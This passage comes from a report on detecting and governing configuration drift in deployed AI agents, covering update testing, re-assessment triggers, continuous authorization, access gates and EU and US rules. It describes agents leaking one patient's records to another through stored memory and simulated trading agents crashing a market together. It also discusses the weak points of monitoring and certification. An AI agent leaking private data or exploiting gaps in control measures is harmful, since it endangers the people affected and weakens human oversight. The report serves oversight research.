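Every update passes, but the eighth raises the failure rate above 1%. If the firm had used the same 25% rule to compare each update with the original version, it would have rejected the second update.

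Medical statisticians call this gradual decline "bio-creep". *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated updates to diagnostic software and measured the share of ill people it detected and the share of healthy people it cleared. Each update made one measure 2.5 percentage points worse and the other 1.25 points better, alternating which one got worse. When the approval rule compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures ended well below their starting values. Rules that required comparison with every earlier approved version limited the decline.

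Comparing each new version only with the original can allow software to lose earlier improvements. In one simulation, updates improved the software for a while, then alternately made it worse and better. A rule based only on comparison with the original let the software lose much of what it had gained. A firm should therefore compare each new version with both the original and the versions approved since.

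The long comparison can also be much easier to make. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents after updates, gives a formula for the number of runs, n, that each version needs:

n ≥ (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and the z values depend on the chances of a false alarm (α) and a missed decline (β) that the assessor will accept. With α at 5% and β at 20%, detecting a rise from 0.2% to 0.25% takes about 111,000 runs of each version, while detecting the rise from 0.2% to 1.19% takes about 870. A firm that ran 1,000 tests per version would probably miss each increase between updates, but by the eighth update it would probably notice the difference from the original.

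Ideally the firm runs the old and new versions side by side, because conditions change as well as the agent. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that earlier methods for controlling accumulated errors assume stable data. If a provider has withdrawn the original model, the firm has only old results to compare against and cannot easily tell whether a difference comes from its updates or from changed conditions, such as more convincing forgeries. A fixed ceiling on the failure rate is useful here because it doesn't require a comparison with the original.

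### Long runs, many agents and market shocks

Testing an agent that starts with an empty memory cannot show how it will behave after months of use. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of accumulated memory by saving an agent's memory after different numbers of ordinary interactions. They gave the same requests to each saved version and to an agent without memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent without memory behaved safely and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent with memory had stored.

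Violations caused by memory tended to rise as the agents accumulated memories, even though nobody was attacking the agents. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice answers a diabetic patient's question with details from another patient's records. This can happen without any change to the agent's permissions. The reported rates come largely from requests that had caused trouble in a pilot, so they do not measure how common such leaks are. Randomly chosen requests produced the same upward trend at lower rates.

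The comparison without memory was essential. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran agents on 1,867 emails from a mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations accumulated with and without memory. The emails themselves had become more sensitive as the company's troubles grew. Shuffling the interactions suggested that what an agent had stored mattered more than the order in which it arrived, so assessors may need to test fewer orders.

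Simulations with many agents can reveal harm that no test of a single agent would show. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how three language models traded one position, then let hundreds of agents that decided in the same way trade in a simulated market. After one fake headline, 400 agents crashed the market in every run. Each agent sold its whole position in one order, which would have looked like a single hasty sale in a test of one agent, but here all the orders arrived within one decision cycle.

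A financial stress test applies a specified shock and measures the losses and the recovery. Wang and Saxena simulated a crash the size of the one in 2010, without any attacker. The price fell by 9.2%, but it fell by 17.3% when 400 agents that sold into falling prices joined the market. Automatic halts that did not wait for the language model, and hard loss limits outside it, removed both the additional fall and the headline crash.

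US exchanges pause trading in a large stock when its price moves too far, but this pause did not start in any of the test's 300 headline runs. It would not have protected a firm that listed it as a safeguard against this kind of crash. For a growing deployment, the assessor could repeat the simulation with 50, 100, 200 and 400 agents to see at what size the trouble begins.

### What the tests should report

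Before a firm approves the next change, it needs to know the first unsafe step, which an overall score would hide. This is the earliest point in a trajectory at which risk exceeds the limit or there is no longer a workable way back. If the start-up switches off its own limit and the platform later raises its limit, exposure passes $10 million at the second step, but the first step is already unsafe because it removes the start-up's guaranteed way back.

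The "fewest changes to danger" is the smallest number of plausible changes that would take the current configuration over the risk limit. For the start-up, it is two at first and one after either limit has loosened. The number doesn't reflect how likely the changes are. One change that requires a new law may be less likely than three that a manager can make in an afternoon, so the report should also name who can make each change.

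Recovery time runs from when the firm detects the problem until risk is back below the limit. Suppose the start-up's agent has built up a $500 million position and the market can absorb sales of $50 million a day. Even if management blocks new purchases within minutes, getting down to $10 million takes ten trading days. A test that timed only the change of settings would give a recovery time of minutes.

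### Cost, choice of scenarios and realism

Running 870 tests on each of 64 configurations takes 55,680 runs. At an assumed 50 cents a run, that costs nearly $28,000, which might be reasonable for a trading firm but not for the wholesaler. The wholesaler could instead test a handful of likely configurations on old invoices and forgeries, though this would catch only large declines. El Filali and Bedar argue that small, imperfect test sets are useful early in development, when changes tend to have large effects.

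Not every update needs the full set of tests. The five programming harnesses that Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. Quality most often fell after changes to the parts that communicate with the model or select the information it receives. A firm could run its full tests after these changes and a shorter set after others, but it would need to check that the same parts matter for safety.

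Large simulations can replace agents with less expensive programs that imitate them. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026), a study of digital currencies meant to hold a steady value, uses language models to discover stress scenarios, but its large experiments use simple programs that reproduce the models' typical behaviour at a thousandth of the cost. These programs can only repeat behaviour somebody has already measured, so replacing the model would mean measuring the new model's behaviour.

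An assessor who wants a deployment to pass can leave out changes that might make it fail. Writing the list before testing, with a source for each entry, makes this harder. The firm can also compare the list with the changes that later occur. If ten changes happened last year and only six were on the list, the firm has a rough idea of how much its planning misses. A covering design adds combinations that the assessor didn't pick, but it can vary only the settings someone thought to include.

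The objection that simulations are unrealistic is harder to answer. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed simulated economies and found few that included institutions with evolving rules or that researchers continually checked against real data. Simulating configuration drift requires both, because banks and regulators respond to what agents do. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), a simulation study, warns that its results are not forecasts of real crises. Agents may also behave differently if they recognise that they are in a simulation.

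A simulated failure is still useful because it gives the firm a specific sequence to prevent or investigate. Success in simulation is weaker evidence, and *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) recommends following it with gradual deployment, close monitoring and continued testing on simulated and recorded real cases. The firm can also test the simulation against past changes. For example, if the wholesaler knows what happened after it stopped checking small payments, it can see whether the simulation reproduces that result before using it to decide whether to stop checking larger ones.

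## Re-assessing agents and adjusting their access when something changes

Tests before launch cover only the changes somebody has predicted, so a firm also has to decide when to test again. It could re-assess its agent on fixed dates, after any change on a prepared list, or when it notices a warning sign.

### When to re-assess

The wholesaler's invoice agent shows what each approach would miss.

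| What happens | Yearly review | Review after a listed change | Review after a warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner stops checks on small payments | Up to a year late | Prompt, if the list includes approval rules | Only after someone notices a bad payment |
| The vendor replaces the model without notice | Up to a year late | Missed | Prompt only if the agent's behaviour visibly changes |
| The agent stores a mistaken rule about bank details | Up to a year late | Missed, because nobody changed a setting | Only after the rule causes a visible error |
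| The bank starts accepting payments from agents | Up to a year late, or missed if the review covers only the firm's own settings | Missed, unless the list includes the bank's rules and the firm hears about the change | Nothing to notice until the agent uses the new access |

With yearly reviews, a change goes unexamined for six months on average. If ten forged €900 invoices got through each month, the wholesaler would lose about €54,000 in that time. Monthly reviews would reduce the average loss to about €4,500, but the wholesaler would have to pay for twelve reviews a year.

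Changes by outside institutions are the hardest to catch because the firm may not know about them. The firm could keep a list of the outside rules its assessment relies on, such as the bank's ban on agents, and have a named person check the list every month. If the bank sent notice of new terms, that person would then know to ask whether they change what the agent can do.

Warning signs are most useful when they appear before any loss. A firm could watch for payments that its software blocks, an agent's first use of a new service, or a sharp fall in the time reviewers spend on each approval. When it blocks a bad action, the firm also needs to repair the cause. Chen and colleagues distinguish between these two steps and recommend testing whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again.

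A sensible firm would probably use all three triggers, with the fixed date as a backstop for changes that nobody listed or noticed.

### Keeping a record that reviewers can compare

Reviewing an agent after a listed change requires knowing what changed. *AgentRiskBOM* proposes a record of the agent's model, tools, credentials, memory, autonomy, approval rules and logs, modelled on a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the components in a program. The firm saves a new version of the record with each release, and a program lists the differences for a reviewer to examine before the release goes ahead.

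Comparing the invoice agent with the version the accountant approved would show that the bookkeeper now reviews only payments above €1,000 and that the agent now has credentials for a payment account. The reviewer would see both changes together, even if the owner had made them months apart. A reviewer who compared the agent only with its previous release could miss this combination.

In a test on the records of 13 open-source agents, the program found and correctly classified all 33 changes that the researchers had made to the records, all in fields it was designed to compare. The test does not show whether the program would help with a change that nobody recorded. A bank's decision to admit agents would also go unrecorded, because none of the record's ten groups of fields covers the rules of outside institutions. A firm could add such a field, but someone would have to keep it up to date.

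The records also include a risk score, which is less dependable than the list of differences. Two scoring methods ranked the 13 agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, but gave them the same risk label only 46% of the time. A reviewer should look at the changes and not approve a release just because its label stayed the same.

### Reducing authority when evidence no longer applies

When a firm notices a change, it has to decide what the agent may do until someone has re-assessed it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes software that makes this decision automatically. The principal sets the maximum authority the agent can have, and the software grants only as much of it as current evidence supports.

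The process begins with a piece of evidence, e, such as a test result. It counts at time t only if it passes two checks, where ∧ means "and" and Xₜ stands for the current state of the agent and its surroundings:

Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)

Evidence is valid if it is authentic and has not expired. It is applicable if current conditions match those it assumes. A test result from a calm market can still be valid during a crash, but it no longer applies.

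Evidence that passes both checks supports claims, such as "this agent can trade safely without supervision". A policy turns the supported claims into limits on what the agent may do. Whenever those limits change, the software increases a version number called the authority epoch. Each approved action carries the version number from when it was approved, and a checkpoint rejects any action with an old number. An order waiting in a queue therefore cannot go through if the limits have changed since its approval.

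Shajari tested the system with a trading agent and a simulated broker. The principal's ceiling was $30,000 per order, but the policy allowed only $10,000 even in normal conditions. The agent, its tools and its credentials stayed the same, and only the market changed.

| Market | Does the evidence apply? | Largest order | What the agent may do | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Yes | $10,000 | Trade live without approval | 1 |
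| Unfamiliar | No | $1,000 | Propose simulated orders for a person to approve | 2 |
| Familiar again | Yes | $10,000 | Trade live without approval | 3 |

In another test, the agent tried to use an approval from epoch 1 after the system had moved to epoch 2. The checkpoint rejected the order before it reached the broker. Changing a dashboard's colour theme correctly left the agent's authority unchanged.

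The same approach could cover changes made by an outside institution. The trading start-up could record the platform's $5 million limit as a condition of its evidence. If the platform raised that limit, the evidence would stop applying and the agent would lose authority until someone tested it again. This would work only if the start-up had recorded the condition and the software could detect the new limit.

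Shajari's evidence comes from one domain with a simulated broker. The tests show that the software followed its rules when the market setting changed. They do not show that it could recognise an unfamiliar market by itself or prevent losses. The checkpoint also cannot withdraw an order that has already reached a real broker.

An agent's access depends as much on the policy as on the evidence. With the same evidence in the unfamiliar market, a cautious policy cut the order limit to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while a more tolerant one allowed live orders of up to $5,000. A start-up under competitive pressure could keep the whole system running while gradually loosening the policy, which would itself be configuration drift.

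### Gates and certificates that depend on an agent's settings

Outside institutions could also adjust an agent's access through conditional gates, which set the terms of access based on verified properties of the agent. Donnat offers four examples as illustrations, not as recommended rules.

| Gate | Applies to agents with high autonomy in | Terms of access |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Perception and learning | A limit on the rate of requests, and a log of all data the agent takes in |
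| Labour market | Execution and planning | A person approves each task, and the agent may not solicit tasks by itself |
| Resource access | Orchestration and learning | A fixed ceiling on computing power, which only a person can raise |
| Financial infrastructure | Orchestration | No credit or share trading unless a person also authorises it, though ordinary payments are allowed |

If the agent's settings change, the gate can withdraw or renegotiate access without waiting for the principal. This gives some protection when a firm loosens its supervision of the agent.

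But the four policies would not stop the drift in Donnat's trading example. Her financial policy applies to agents with high autonomy in orchestration, and the trading agent has low autonomy there. She suggests a separate rule for that case, with requirements such as disclosing positions or delaying clearing. All four policies also depend only on the agent's autonomy, so their terms would stay the same if another institution opened its gate. Yet Donnat argues that the risk of opening one gate depends on the state of the others.

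Gates could check the autonomy certificates proposed in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. A certificate would state the highest of the five autonomy levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and working environment. To get one, the developer would submit the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level. An independent body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate, which developers and other agents could then read.

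A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again, although Feng and colleagues suggest a faster process for minor updates. They propose testing the agent first without help, then with increasing user involvement until it succeeds often enough. Identifying a level 1 agent this way could take five rounds, so they suggest starting at the level the tester expects.

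Both proposals work only if someone can verify the agent's settings. A bank could require a digitally signed record of an agent's configuration. The signature would show who vouched for the record and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the record matched the agent now running. Human supervision is even harder to verify. A certifier can test whether an agent asks for approval, but cannot tell whether the wholesaler's bookkeeper will still be reading the requests six months later.

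Firms may also have reasons to report false settings, and Donnat acknowledges that agents may misrepresent their configuration. Suppose a firm gains €20,000 a year by declaring that a person approves every payment when nobody does. If the bank audits 5% of firms each year and always detects the lie, the penalty would have to exceed €400,000 to make lying unprofitable on average. A small firm might not be able to pay that much, so more frequent audits would probably work better than a larger penalty.

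Renewing a certificate can also take too long. If it takes two weeks and the software changes every week, the certificate is out of date when it arrives. The programming harnesses that Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied changed at least weekly. The firm would have to postpone updates, run an uncertified version or rely on a faster process that examines less. Postponing an update can also be dangerous if it fixes a security flaw.

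The cost would fall most heavily on small developers. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that meeting the AI Act's requirements for certain high-risk systems costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system. If certificates cost anything like that, few small businesses could afford one for each agent. A vendor could certify one standard setup and share the cost among its customers, but a customer who connected another tool would no longer be covered.

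Gates can avoid some of these difficulties by enforcing limits themselves. A bank that caps every agent's payments at €500 does not need to know how autonomous the agent is. The cap would also restrict carefully supervised agents, but no firm could evade it by lying about its settings. For small businesses, a simple cap may be better than a certificate.

### How current rules treat changed systems

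The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, a check that a system meets the Act's requirements, when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Another company that makes such a change can become the system's legal provider and take on the provider's duties.

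The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reports that they were postponed to 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and to 2 August 2028 for systems subject to product regulation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms that legislators have amended the Act and that it will take full effect in 2028.

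*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, shows that changes can be hard to classify. In one example, a retailer buys a system that ranks job applicants, then uses it to assess employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings. This is probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether it would be one if the retailer only lowered the score needed for the shortlist, or if the vendor replaced the underlying model. The classification depends partly on which changes the original assessment anticipated, so a provider can reduce later re-assessment by defining that assessment broadly.

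General-purpose agents fit this system poorly because, as CERRE points out, they often have no original conformity assessment to compare a change with. An agent might also start contributing to a high-risk activity, such as recruitment, even though no one deployed it for that purpose. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines cover agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This could close part of the gap, but many economic agents would remain outside these requirements because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include paying suppliers' invoices or trading a firm's own shares.

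Developers of the most advanced models have separate commitments under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The July 2025 version requires them to update their report on a model when a material change, such as access to additional tools, undermines the model's safety case. They must generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. However, the Code covers the developer's model and not each customer's configuration, and a developer might never learn that a wholesaler has stopped reviewing small payments.

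Regulators of medical software in the United States have a more developed way to plan for change. Since December 2022, the law has allowed manufacturers to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. Changes that follow the plan do not need a new application. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan for AI-enabled software describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks.

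### A pre-approved range for an agent

A similar plan for the invoice agent could let the wholesaler make small changes quickly and require a full assessment for larger ones. The figures here are invented.

| Setting | Pre-approved range | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Model | New versions from the same vendor | The new version catches at least as many test forgeries as the version first approved |
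| Payments without review | Up to €500 each and €2,000 a day in total | The bookkeeper checks a random tenth afterwards |
| Recipients | Suppliers already on file | Their bank details have not changed for 30 days |
| Tools | New tools that only read data | The combined permissions pass a closure check |
| Access that an outside institution opens | None | The agent cannot use it until the firm completes a new assessment |

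If software enforces the payment limits, the agent can pay out at most €44,000 without review over 22 working days, no matter how many forgeries arrive or how much the bank raises its own limit.

The assessor would need to test the least restrictive combination in the plan, with the new model, the highest payment limits and all the permitted tools.

The last row covers the changes that ordinary re-assessment is most likely to miss. If a bank starts letting agents make payments, the firm's agents still can't make them until the firm decides to allow it. Shajari's prototype similarly rejected a new type of derivatives trade that the principal had never authorised. A firm can also copy an outside limit it relies on into its own software, as the trading start-up could with the platform's $5 million limit.

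Blocking new access does not help when the consequences of an existing action change. Suppose the invoice agent already emails suppliers to confirm prices, and a new law makes those confirmations binding. The agent has no new tool or permission, but its mistakes now cost more. New bank terms that make customers liable for their agents' payments would have a similar effect. So the plan would need to lapse when the law or an important contract changed, and someone would have to watch for such changes.

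### When no single party caused the drift

CERRE describes a hospital with four linked AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and the third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The fourth helps to allocate beds. The first system's vendor then updates it, following a plan declared in advance, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the second and third systems were tested with a different pattern of estimates from the one they now receive. The alarms could become less reliable even though nobody changed the alarm system and no vendor made a substantial modification.

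One possible rule would hold whoever made the last change solely responsible. It is easy to apply, but that change may have been small, and everyone who loosened a limit earlier would escape responsibility. Firms would also have a reason to loosen their controls before a bank or regulator acted.

It would make more sense for the organisation that runs the agents, such as a hospital or start-up, to have the first duty to act. That organisation is best placed to know how its systems fit together and can usually pause them quickly. Pausing should not count as an admission of fault, or firms will hesitate while they argue about liability. A court or contract can settle later who pays for any harm.

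The organisation cannot do this without information from others. Vendors should announce model changes before they take effect, and banks or platforms should give notice before loosening a limit. Three months' notice would have given the start-up enough time to rebuild its own limit. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) find that responsibility for agent risk is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and that none of them can ensure safety alone.

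Each task also needs a named person responsible for it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that the Code requires a developer to allocate: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These roles apply within one company, but a firm, its vendor and its bank could divide similar roles by contract and specify who monitors each gate and who may suspend access.

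Some drift is visible only from outside any one firm. For example, a hundred start-ups might hold the same position while each stays within its own limit. The trading platform or clearinghouse can see more of their combined exposure and could slow new orders, while a regulator could act across several platforms. A small firm may lack the expertise to recognise a dangerous change in its own agent. The wholesaler's bank could help by holding agents' payments to new recipients for two days unless the customer deliberately turned off the delay.
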